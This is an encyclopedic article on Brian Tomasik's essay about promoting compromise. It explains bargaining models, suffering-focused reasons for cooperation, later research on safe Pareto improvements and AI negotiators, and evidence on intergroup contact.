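# Brian Tomasik's "Possible Ways to Promote Compromise"

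## The essay and the idea of compromise behind it

*Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* is an essay by Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics who prioritizes reducing suffering in people, animals and possible future minds. He wrote it in the fall of 2013 and last revised it on 5 February 2016. The essay lists ideas from political science, international relations, sociology and ethics for making compromise more likely among individuals, countries and value systems. Compromise here means a settlement in which parties with different values each give up part of what they want instead of fighting for all of it.

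The Foundational Research Institute, a small organization for research on future suffering, published the essay. The institute began in July 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, so the essay dates from its first months. In March 2020 it renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), explaining that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for the work it did. Tomasik is an advisor to the center, and his website, Reducing Suffering, groups the essay with seven others under "Cooperation and peace".

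Eight of the list's fourteen headings deal with people and institutions: a "moral melting pot" (moving people with different moral views towards each other's values), us-versus-them distinctions, transparency and reputation, democracy and trade, internationalism, cultural exchange, female empowerment, and global governance. The other six deal with knowledge and tools: compromise theory, rationality, better information, technologies for compromise, the net effect of game theory, and charities that promote cooperation.

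Tomasik lists these ideas without ranking them or turning them into a plan. The entries range from a few lines to a page, and three of the headings end in a question mark. He thinks promoting internationalism is very likely good but says he does not know how its cost-effectiveness compares with that of other causes. He also expects few easy wins, because so many people already work for peace and dialogue.

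Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, comes up in only two of the fourteen entries. A reader with no interest in AI could use nearly all the others. In the entry on global governance, Tomasik compares a possible race between two major powers to build AGI with the Cold War. In the entry on game theory, he guesses that understanding game theory better would help rivals cooperate over AGI.

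### Why a settlement can beat a fight

Tomasik (2013) gives the reasoning behind the list in a companion essay from the same year, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which imagines a future with two ideologies. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. The two sides are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. If total victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth 0, and the odds are equal, each side expects 50 from the race.

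The welfarists could make an offer instead. They would remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects on which no large animal depends. They would keep some of every species, and they might add robot animals or simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory. Each side then gets a certain 60 instead of an expected 50, so the gains from compromise, compared with fighting on, are 10 each. Economists call a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off a Pareto improvement. This compromise is one only in advance, because whichever side would have won the race ends up with 60 instead of 100.

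Where do the extra points come from? Tomasik illustrates the possible settlements with a curve:

ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100

In a world arranged entirely to the ecologists' taste, the welfarists score 0. Raising their score to 10 takes 1 point from the ecologists, while raising it from 90 to 100 takes 19. The ecologists lose little at first because the welfarists can begin with termites and leave the big, majestic animals until last. Fighting gives a straight line. If the welfarists win with probability p, the two sides' expected values are 100p and 100(1 − p), which always add up to 100. The compromise curve bows out above that line, and the space between the two is what the sides can gain by settling.

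Diminishing returns can also bend the curve, even when both sides want the same resources. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, restates the bargain with the United States and China as the rivals. In its example, each power starts with 10 units of resources, and the winner of the race would hold 10,000 and the loser 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it owns. At even odds, each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Both would accept the split as long as each had a chance of winning between roughly 8 and 92 percent.

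For some pairs of values, the curve doesn't bow. If one side wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and neither minds risk, then a sure two-thirds of the resources is worth as much to the paperclip side as a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who both value worship but serve different gods. They probably have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, since no single act of worship can serve both gods.

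### How the sides divide the gains

Many settlements would be better for both sides than a fight. On Tomasik's curve with equal odds, the welfarists could get anything from 50 to about 71 while the ecologists still got at least 50. To pick one settlement, Tomasik uses the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. That point is what each side can expect without a settlement, here its chance of winning times the value of winning.

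If w is the welfarists' value and e is the ecologists', the compromise under equal power maximizes (w − 50)(e − 50) along the curve e = 100 − w²/100. Substituting for e and setting the derivative to zero gives 3w² − 100w − 5000 = 0, so w is about 61 and e about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the product becomes (w − 20)(e − 80) and the equation becomes 3w² − 40w − 2000 = 0, so w is about 33 and e about 89. Tomasik gives 34 and 88 because he found the maximum from a table of even numbers.

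| | Equal odds | Ecologists 80%, welfarists 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarists, if they fight | 50 | 20 |
| Welfarists, if they settle | 60.8 | 33.3 |
| Ecologists, if they fight | 50 | 80 |
| Ecologists, if they settle | 63.1 | 88.9 |

The settlement is power-weighted, meaning that each side's share depends on its chance of winning a fight, not on how many people it has or the merit of its cause. This is because either side can walk away. Under the terms that suited equal rivals, the stronger ecologists would get 63, but they could expect 80 from fighting, so they would refuse. Tomasik concedes that power-weighting is "might makes right" and offends common intuitions about fairness, but he sees no way around it. Even if a welfarist counts every animal equally in her own ethics, the animals affect the bargain only through her side's odds of winning.

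Those odds concern the eventual outcome, so a movement's present size is a poor guide to them. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering has room to grow and should not settle early for too little. He compares it with a startup weighing a buyout, though his example also shows the risk of holding out. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. The terms of a deal also depend on each side's leverage within it. If the staple makers can fit paperclips inside their staples without losing anything, they can demand more than their odds alone would justify.

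The model establishes a minimum for any deal, since no side will knowingly accept less than it expects from fighting. It does not determine which deal real bargainers would reach. Other bargaining solutions rest on other axioms, and with three or more factions, some may break away and make their own deal.

Moral trade is closely related to this kind of settlement but has a different floor. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the opening example of *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and each thinks the world is better for it. The floor here is that, without an agreement, each would have gone on living as before. Neither was trying to defeat the other, so their relative power hardly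 matters. The doubt is whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, a problem Ord calls counterfactual trust, whereas between rivals the doubt is about who would have won.

Ord's second example is closer to Tomasik's race. A supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns, and agree to send the money to Oxfam instead. Without the agreement, their donations would cancel out. The website Repledge tried to arrange such swaps between Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 US election. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before anyone could trade.

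### When compromise fails

Rivals settle less often than one would expect if compromise is so attractive. One possible reason is that some agents' values lead them to prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. An agent might think, for example, that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To that agent, a half chance of all the matter M in the reachable universe is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only M²/4, so it will prefer to fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. The political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view of state leaders. He compares a leader who preferred the gamble to a compulsive gambler, and can suggest only Hitler as a possible case. The essay's heading on female empowerment is relevant to this risk-taking because Tomasik holds that women are on average more risk-averse than men and far less violent.

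Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out to explain why leaders with ordinary attitudes to risk still go to war. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that leaves each side more than $30. The room for agreement here comes from the cost of fighting. Tomasik's race has no such cost, and adding one would only widen the range of acceptable deals. Fearon finds three things that could keep rational states from reaching a bargain they would both prefer to war.

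The first is private information. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Tomasik wonders whether something similar keeps two evenly matched bull seals from splitting a harem of 100 cows and avoiding injury. His headings on transparency and better information address this obstacle directly. The one on rationality addresses a related problem, people who disagree despite having the same facts. Fearon would attribute that to the limits of human reasoning, since fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate.

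Compromise is harder when nobody can enforce promises. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists agree to share whatever the first AGI makes possible. The side about to win would get 60 by keeping its word and 100 by breaking it, and nothing forces it to keep its word. Tomasik describes the race as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. When the same players meet repeatedly, the dilemma is "iterated", and fear of retaliation can make cooperation the better choice. Strategies that never defected first but answered defection in kind did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Rivals in an AGI race could behave this way at intermediate steps, but after the last step the loser may have no means to retaliate. Forethought faces the same difficulty,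 because sanctions and a damaged reputation mean little to a power that can take everything by breaking the deal.

Most of the institutional proposals address this second obstacle. Reputation scores penalize betrayal later, trade gives each side something to lose, democracy under the rule of law gives losers a reason to accept the result, and a world government could enforce bargains. Researchers in compromise theory would look for agreements that could survive sudden technological change, and game theory can help identify side-payments that make cooperation worthwhile. Moral blending also addresses this obstacle, because Tomasik regards emotions as a form of pre-commitment. A welfarist who has come to care about ecosystems will spare some of them after victory even if no one can force her to.

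Fearon's remaining obstacle is a prize that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds it the least convincing of the three because rivals can pay each other, link issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery can divide the chance of winning any prize, but the loser then has to honor the result.

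In practice, people do treat some things as indivisible. Tomasik notes that offering money for a sacred value, such as a claim to holy land, tends to make its holders less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another. Fearon attributes much of the apparent indivisibility of territory to domestic politics. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land freely, but the rise of nationalism made that far harder for later leaders. Tomasik addresses this problem under his headings on us-versus-them distinctions, internationalism and cultural exchange. He also hopes that machine translation, his one example of a technology for compromise, would reduce the role of language in dividing nations.

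## Why someone focused on suffering would promote compromise

Tomasik wants compromise because he expects it to reduce suffering. His outlook belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. Negative utilitarians hold the strictest version, in which nothing else matters. People with such views seem unlikely to compromise, since almost any deal would leave some of the suffering they want to end.

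Much of the suffering that worries Tomasik is in the future. He fears that computers will run suffering subroutines, which are parts of a computer process that might themselves be able to suffer. He imagines a robotics company whose very effective training algorithm causes its robots conscious pain. Campaigners demand a ban, and after a long fight the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. A civilization that settled other star systems could run enormous numbers of suffering subroutines, and a risk of suffering on that astronomical scale is called an s-risk.

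### The argument for cooperation

Tomasik develops this argument across several essays from 2013 and 2014. It starts from the premise behind the race between ecologists and welfarists, that whoever controls the first AGI may fix the values that shape the far future. This holds only if an AGI can keep its goals indefinitely, and Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to preserve goals reliably in complex systems that keep learning. If the goals drift, any compromise written into the first AGI will drift too.

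He also expects hurried developers to leave out safeguards. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), he argues that a team in a race needs something that can win, even if it falls well short of what the team would like. Protections for suffering subroutines are easy to drop. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he suggests that a race would make the future "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%" worse, a range so wide that it mostly reflects his uncertainty. A calmer world could still help even if nobody bargained with suffering reducers directly, because laws to protect sentient software would need a stable society to pass and enforce them.

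Few people put suffering first, and they would probably lose a fight for control. Power-weighting entitles them to only a small share of any deal, but that share could be worth much more than their chance of victory. Suppose the animal welfarists in the earlier example had a 1 percent chance of winning the race. Fighting would be worth 1 point to them. On Tomasik's curve, the Nash bargain would give them about 6 points and leave the ecologists with 99.6, slightly more than the 99 they could expect from fighting. The welfarists gain this much because the ecologists lose almost nothing by granting their first few requests.

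Tomasik thinks many requests about computer suffering would also require little sacrifice. Negative utilitarians want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but they don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. He compares suffering subroutines to pollution. People who dislike smoke can pay a factory to run more cleanly. Similarly, negative utilitarians could give up stars and planets that they otherwise had some chance of controlling if other factions agreed to use painless algorithms that need slightly more resources. But if the painful algorithm is far better than any substitute, a faction with a 1 percent share may not have enough to trade for the change, and it may end up with something like the robotics company's exemption for crucial cases.

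The last premise is that helping other value systems invites help in return. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) describes two clubs with booths at a fair, one for the text editor Emacs and one for its rival Vi. An hour spent publicizing the whole fair brings each club 10 signups. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 signups and the other club none. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it counts every signup for the other club as canceling half of one of its own.

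If both clubs work on publicity, each scores 10, and if both work on their own booths, each scores 7.5. But whatever the other club does, a club scores 10 points more by choosing its own booth, so a single fair is a prisoner's dilemma. However, the fair may be held again next year, and the other club will remember how it was treated. Tomasik also expects gratitude, reputation and social norms to reward generosity. His rule is to help other value systems when it takes little sacrifice, to forgo small gains that would seriously harm them, and to stop if their supporters turn out to be uncooperative. He admits that niceness can fail, and cites Barack Obama's concessions to Republicans, which he thinks won nothing in return.

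Working for international cooperation is one such favor. Nearly everyone wants peace, so people who promote it may earn some goodwill for a more unusual cause, such as the welfare of software.

### A deliberately low estimate

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik tried to quantify the value of such work with a Fermi calculation, a rough estimate that multiplies a chain of guesses. He considered one scenario, in which two superpowers compete to build strong AI and people working for cooperation turn the competition into a compromise. He chose inputs he considered conservatively low.

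| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives dangers other than AI for the next few centuries | 40% |
| It develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build the AI | 10% |
| A full-scale effort turns competition into compromise | 10% |
| One person-year as a share of that effort | 1 in 10 billion |
| Reduction in suffering from compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
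| The two countries' different values would persist in their AIs | 10% |
| Discount in case the work backfires | 0.3 |

The full-scale effort would occupy 50 million people, about one working adult in a hundred, for 200 years. Tomasik gets the reduction of 1 in 1,000 by supposing that victory for one superpower would lead to suffering of X and victory for the other to 1.02X. At even odds the expected amount is 1.01X, which he assumes a compromise would reduce to 1.009X. Multiplying all ten inputs gives 6 × 10⁻²¹, the fraction of future suffering that one person-year of work would avert.

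To estimate how much suffering is at stake, Tomasik starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support 10⁴⁸ years of human experience. He assumes that one part in 100,000 of this would be suffering, that colonization on this scale has a one in 100 million chance of happening, and that there is a one in 10 billion chance that people alive today are in a position to influence so many minds. That leaves 10²⁵ suffering-years. Multiplying the two results gives 60,000 suffering-years averted for each year of work.

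Tomasik does not want anyone to quote this figure beside ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates, such as a health charity's cost per year of healthy life. He says that his inputs are noisy and arbitrary, and that most of the value of compromise probably comes from paths he left out. Changing a single input can greatly change the answer. If he had put the chance that we can influence the far future at one in 100,000, the answer would have been 6 billion suffering-years. Treating strong AI as certain would have a smaller effect, multiplying the original answer by five.

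Tomasik guesses that efforts to promote cooperation have a 65 percent chance of promoting it and a 35 percent chance of hindering it by the same amount, for example because activists upset a stable nuclear balance. He therefore discounts the benefit by a factor of 0.3, the difference between the two chances. At 50–50, the expected benefit would be zero, however vast the future. At 45–55, each year of work would add 20,000 expected suffering-years. This discount is the only input that can make the benefit negative, and Tomasik offers no data for it. His figure is a lower bound only for someone who already believes that such work does more good than harm.

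Tomasik puts more weight on a reason he doesn't try to quantify. Much future suffering may come from sources nobody can anticipate today, and cooperation would leave later generations with better institutions and values for dealing with them. This argument doesn't rely on the invented probabilities, but it too assumes that people know which efforts make the world more cooperative.

### Space colonization and the 2015 note

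Even successful cooperation might increase suffering, because a stable world is less likely to destroy itself and so more likely to colonize space, which Tomasik expects to add greatly to suffering. In his list of ways to promote compromise, he says that surveillance and stronger government probably make colonization more likely by reducing catastrophic risks.

The low estimate leaves out the effect of cooperation on the chance of colonization, which could easily be large enough to matter. At the bottom of Tomasik's range, a race makes the future 10 percent worse. If all the suffering in question depends on colonization, cooperation would then reduce expected suffering only if it raised the chance of colonization by less than a tenth, say from 50 percent to under 55 percent. With the low estimate's benefit of 1 in 1,000, a rise from 50 percent to 50.05 percent would cancel the gain.

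Tomasik proposes another bargain. He has serious reservations about space colonization but would let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return. He also thinks they should work on making colonization more humane and better governed instead of making it more likely. But suffering reducers probably couldn't stop colonization anyway, so their consent gives them little bargaining power. They would be relying on the colonizers' goodwill, or on whatever else they had to trade.

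In 2013, Tomasik argued that even negative utilitarians might want to prevent catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war, because most of these would leave survivors in a more hostile world with a greater danger of an AGI race. In a note added to the essay on 20 July 2015, he said he was less hopeful about this argument. Some catastrophes, such as malicious uses of biotechnology, seemed to him to carry a nontrivial risk of complete extinction relative to their chance of causing only mayhem and conflict. He therefore no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AGI. He made an exception for AGI because he expected most AGIs to colonize space and spread suffering even without humans.

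In the same essay, Tomasik says that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, even if they came to think catastrophes improved the far future, and should probably oppose them when doing so takes very few resources. This is because so many other people care deeply about preventing short-term disasters, which fits his rule against seriously harming what others value for a small gain. He advises suffering reducers to look for improvements that other people can support too. The note doesn't change his direct case for compromise, since he had already ranked work on cooperation above work on preventing catastrophes.

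### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which asks whether people with different values could reach a nearly ideal future. They think the most likely route is for some people to converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else. But suppose Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

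In Tomasik's model, the worst a side can get is 0, the value of losing. Threats can push the result far below that, because someone may deliberately create suffering that nobody would otherwise have wanted. People who put suffering first are especially exposed. If preventing suffering takes few resources, producing it may too, and an extortionist who knows they fear it most can threaten to create it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, people could destroy most of the future's value by using a small fraction of its resources to carry out threats. Even if nobody carried out a threat, scrupulous groups could lose most of what they had to unscrupulous ones.

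In his Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill is fairly optimistic about moral agreement and trade, but only with s-risks set aside. He calls this "a big caveat", and it leaves out nearly everything that matters to a negative utilitarian.

A fight to the finish would leave the victor with no rivals to extort it or be extorted. But the victor would probably not put reducing suffering first, and the fight itself would give each side reasons to threaten the other. The risk of extortion is a stronger objection to settlements that leave several powers able to make binding threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, and the same technology could bind an extortionist to a threat. They aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last.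 They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifices.

### Compromise theory after the essay

Under the heading "Advancing compromise theory", Tomasik called for more work on unsolved problems in game theory. The center's researchers and their collaborators have since studied one approach, safe Pareto improvements, in detail. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain so that each is at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the bargaining would have gone.

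*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both commissions send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can agree on binding instructions. Each commission must send only its country's leader and must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war.

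| What each country really gets | Both demand | One demands, the other yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Under the new instructions | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

The commissions still score a clash as −3, so they should make the same demands as before. Only the actual result of a clash has changed. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have clashed, neither country loses anything. Each country has to give its instruction only on condition that the other does the same, since otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

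Unlike the ecologists and welfarists, the two parliaments don't need to agree on who would win or what would be fair. Nathaniel Sauerberg, who works on these methods, subtitled a talk "Cooperative Commitments without Compromise"; it is listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026).

A similar approach might make threats less harmful. Bob could send an AI negotiator that gives slightly more weight to preventing some harmless event, such as the deletion of a meaningless file, than to preventing cruelty to animals. Researchers call this a surrogate goal. If the negotiator gave in just as readily to threats against the file, Alice would have no reason to threaten animals, and no animals would be hurt if she carried out her threat. But she could still extort as much from Bob as before.

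Most of Tomasik's 2013 list concerned people and their institutions, but the Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates on AI systems. Its *2025 Plans* prioritized building expertise and working relationships with AI companies, AI safety researchers and government AI safety institutes. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its researchers were studying how language models acquire malicious personas and how to get AIs to use safe Pareto improvements to prevent catastrophic conflict. They had also begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

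Anthony DiGiovanni of the center set out the next steps in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either could see what the other had done. A developer might also forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available.

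Negotiators may also demand more once they know that a clash will be harmless, which gives their rivals a reason to refuse the arrangement. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton partly answer this problem in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. They find that agents that are transparent enough to each other can plausibly have individual reasons to adopt strategies that avoid catastrophic failure. DiGiovanni notes that the result depends on assumptions about what agents believe about rivals who opt out, and on whether agents can verify how a rival would have acted in other circumstances.

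In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) extend these methods to more cases by letting the players pay each other or sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on how the bargaining turns out. With such contracts, a safe Pareto improvement exists in essentially any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced more frequent and larger improvements than earlier ones.

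Better theory could also do harm. Tomasik observed that some people cooperate by instinct in a prisoner's dilemma and might stop once they learn that standard game theory recommends defection. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that researchers hesitate to publish on threats because learning about them can make them more likely. The center is studying when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. Tomasik still favored spreading game theory. He expected rational agents to learn it eventually, because those who didn't would tend to lose resources, and he hoped that emphasizing its cooperative possibilities would lead them to better outcomes.

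## Changing people: shared values, contact and understanding

The first idea on Tomasik's list is moral blending, which means making rivals care about each other's causes so that whoever wins will want to keep a bargain nobody can enforce.

### Moral blending

Tomasik imagines that the ecologists and the welfarists listen to each other until everyone cares equally about ecology and animal welfare. He says that if people then follow their own consciences, they will adopt roughly the policies that two equally powerful factions would have agreed on. Both sides should therefore welcome someone who persuades each to move towards the other, as long as the final mix of values roughly reflects their power.

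Tomasik thinks sympathy for a rival's cause works as a commitment, much as love commits people to look after a partner and anger commits them to retaliate even when this badly harms them. His historical example is religious tolerance, which he thinks may have developed partly in response to Europe's religious wars. He adds that formal agreements such as the Peace of Westphalia also helped, so the example doesn't show how much a change of feeling can achieve alone.

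Tomasik doesn't work out the numbers, but the claim can be checked using his curve, e = 100 − w²/100. Suppose that blended people add the two sides' scores, weighting each by that side's power, and choose the outcome with the highest total. With equal weights, they choose 50 for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists, so the welfarists gain nothing over fighting. If the ecologists have 80 percent of the power, the welfarists get 12.5, less than the 20 they could expect from a fight.

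| | Fight | Nash bargain, Tomasik's curve | Blend, Tomasik's curve | Blend, circular curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarists, equal power | 50 | 60.8 | 50 | 70.7 |
| Ecologists, equal power | 50 | 63.1 | 75 | 70.7 |
| Welfarists with 20% | 20 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Ecologists with 80% | 80 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 |

The welfarists do badly because blended people ignore what each side could have won by fighting. Once the welfarists have 12.5 points, giving them one more takes a quarter of a point from the ecologists, so someone who gives ecology four times as much weight has no reason to give them more. On this curve, both sides gain from blending only if the welfarists hold between 50 and about 61 percent of the power.

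The result changes if the ecologists lose less from the first few concessions. On a circular curve, where w² + e² = 100², an 80–20 blend gives the welfarists 24 and the ecologists 97, and both sides gain at any balance of power. But a Nash bargain on that curve would give the welfarists more, about 42.

It also matters how people combine the two concerns. People who dislike lopsided outcomes might raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, instead of adding the weighted scores. On Tomasik's original curve, the 80–20 blend would then give 33 and 89, the same as the Nash bargain. So his claim can hold, but it depends on the shape of the curve and on how people weigh the two causes together. Weak factions, such as people who put suffering first, have the most to lose if it fails.

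Tomasik makes an exception for groups that expect to lose members through contact. Some religions and cults discourage close ties with outsiders for this reason, and he thinks an altruist could reasonably have the same worry about marrying someone who spends everything on expensive cars and cruises. When nobody can predict which view will win more converts, both sides may agree to talk because each tends to think its own position is obviously more sensible.

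It is also risky for a faction to soften its values alone, because it would lose influence if its rival held firm. In his essay on gains from trade, Tomasik gives a similar example about beliefs. Alice thinks there are about 180 countries in the world, and Bob thinks there are 210. If both move to the middle, they reach 195, the number the US State Department recognizes. But if only Bob moves to the middle and they then average their views, they get 187.5, so their joint decision is worse even though Bob's own belief has improved.

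Beliefs about the nature of morality can help or hinder the blending of values. Moral realists, who think moral questions have true answers, have often persecuted people in the name of the truth, but a modest realist treats disagreement as evidence that she may be wrong. An anti-realist may see no reason to give way to anyone, or may reflect that her own values come from brain wiring no more sacred than anyone else's. Tomasik rejects realism. He compares promoting it for its good effects to telling children about Santa so that they behave, and would rather encourage convergence directly.

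### Contact between groups

One way to produce such sympathy is to bring people together. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which is that contact reduces prejudice when groups meet as equals, cooperate, share goals and have the support of authorities or custom. Tomasik thinks the hypothesis has extensive support and cites an analysis of 515 studies that found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict.

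The 515 studies come from *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which examined prejudice rather than conflict itself. It found that contact usually reduced prejudice and that the benefit typically extended to the other group as a whole. However, only 5 percent of the studies assigned people to contact at random, according to *What We Have Learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019). In the rest, people who were already less prejudiced may have sought out more contact.

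Paluck, Green and Green found 27 randomized experiments on contact between groups that measured results at least a day after the contact began. Of these, 24 reported a positive effect. The average reduction in prejudice was substantial, at 0.39 standard deviations, but effects tended to be smaller in larger studies. In the three studies with analysis plans set in advance, the average was only 0.016. None of the 27 tested racial or ethnic contact among adults over 25, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to influence politicians or generals.

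Researchers have since run many more experiments. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) pooled the results of 41 of them, covering 39,623 participants, and counted only the main outcomes that researchers had registered beforehand. Contact by itself improved attitudes and behavior by 0.08 standard deviations on average, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 percent. Lowe's model predicts that about three-quarters of future programs would have a positive effect.

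The benefits also tend not to extend beyond the people participants meet. In one of the experiments, Iraqi Christians joined football teams that were either all Christian or mixed with Muslims. Six months after the program ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But the researcher detected no effect on whether they would visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, attend a mixed social event or donate to a mixed charity. Moral blending needs this wider kind of change, because a victor has to sympathize with people she has never met.

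Better conditions don't reliably solve the problem. In-person programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better on average than the rest. Norwegian soldiers who shared rooms with ethnic minorities during an eight-week boot camp came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Individual conditions can still matter. In Lowe's own experiment with cricket teams in India, men became friendlier to men from other castes when they played on the same team, but not when they played against them.

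Online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than contact in person. Most of the online experiments paired political opponents in text chats. In one, Americans who discussed the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party felt less hostile towards that party three days later. Online contact may have larger effects because it makes people less anxious, but participants may also have found it easier to guess what the researchers hoped to hear. These results don't show that opponents moved towards each other's values, since people can dislike each other less while still wanting completely different policies.

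### Wider loyalties and a common language

Tomasik also hopes that people will come to see themselves as citizens of the world. Human loyalty has already grown from tribes of about 150 to a nation of more than a billion in China, so he thinks extending it to everyone would not be too large a step. But he also accepts the psychologist Joshua Greene's point that what binds individuals into a group also sets that group against others. A worldwide loyalty would lack the foreigners that nations have always had to define themselves against, unless people discover extraterrestrials, which Tomasik mentions as a later problem.

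He expects exchange to build this loyalty through study abroad, cultural societies, migration, and popular figures such as Jackie Chan. His most specific proposal is to revive a 1990s program that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan. The program fits the evidence on contact fairly well. It could be useful if future officials keep friends across the border, even if their goodwill never spreads to the rest of the population. But both governments opposed it, and it closed because participants had trouble getting visas, which suggests that exchanges may be hardest to arrange between hostile countries, where they would matter most.

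Migration can also create lopsided loyalties. Tomasik attributes much of America's friendship with Europe to the many Americans of European descent. He thinks that pressure from American Jews for aggressive support of Israel may have done international peace more harm than good. Ideally, he says, a country would have so many different groups that none could bias its foreign policy towards a single foreign state.

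A friend suggested machine translation to Tomasik. Esperanto's supporters had hoped that a common language would help people rise above nationality, and Tomasik thought very readable translation would be almost as good. By 2026 software could translate everyday text between the major languages well enough for strangers to hold a conversation. The best evidence of machine translation's effects concerns trade. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that a new translation system on eBay increased exports through the site by about 11 percent.

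Translation's effect on hostility is harder to judge. It could let people who share no language talk online, but the successful chat experiments mostly involved people who already shared one. Sharing a language has also not been enough to stop American Democrats and Republicans from disliking each other.

### Women in power

Tomasik argues that, other things being equal, a country would probably act more peacefully as women gained power. In evolutionary terms, he says, men had more to gain from taking risks, because a man could have many more children by winning status and partners in war, while a woman could bear only so many. The philosopher David Pearce goes further and suggests female-only leadership. Tomasik doubts how much this would help, because the route to high office may favor the most competitive women. He also notes that deterrence and humanitarian intervention require some willingness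 to fight.

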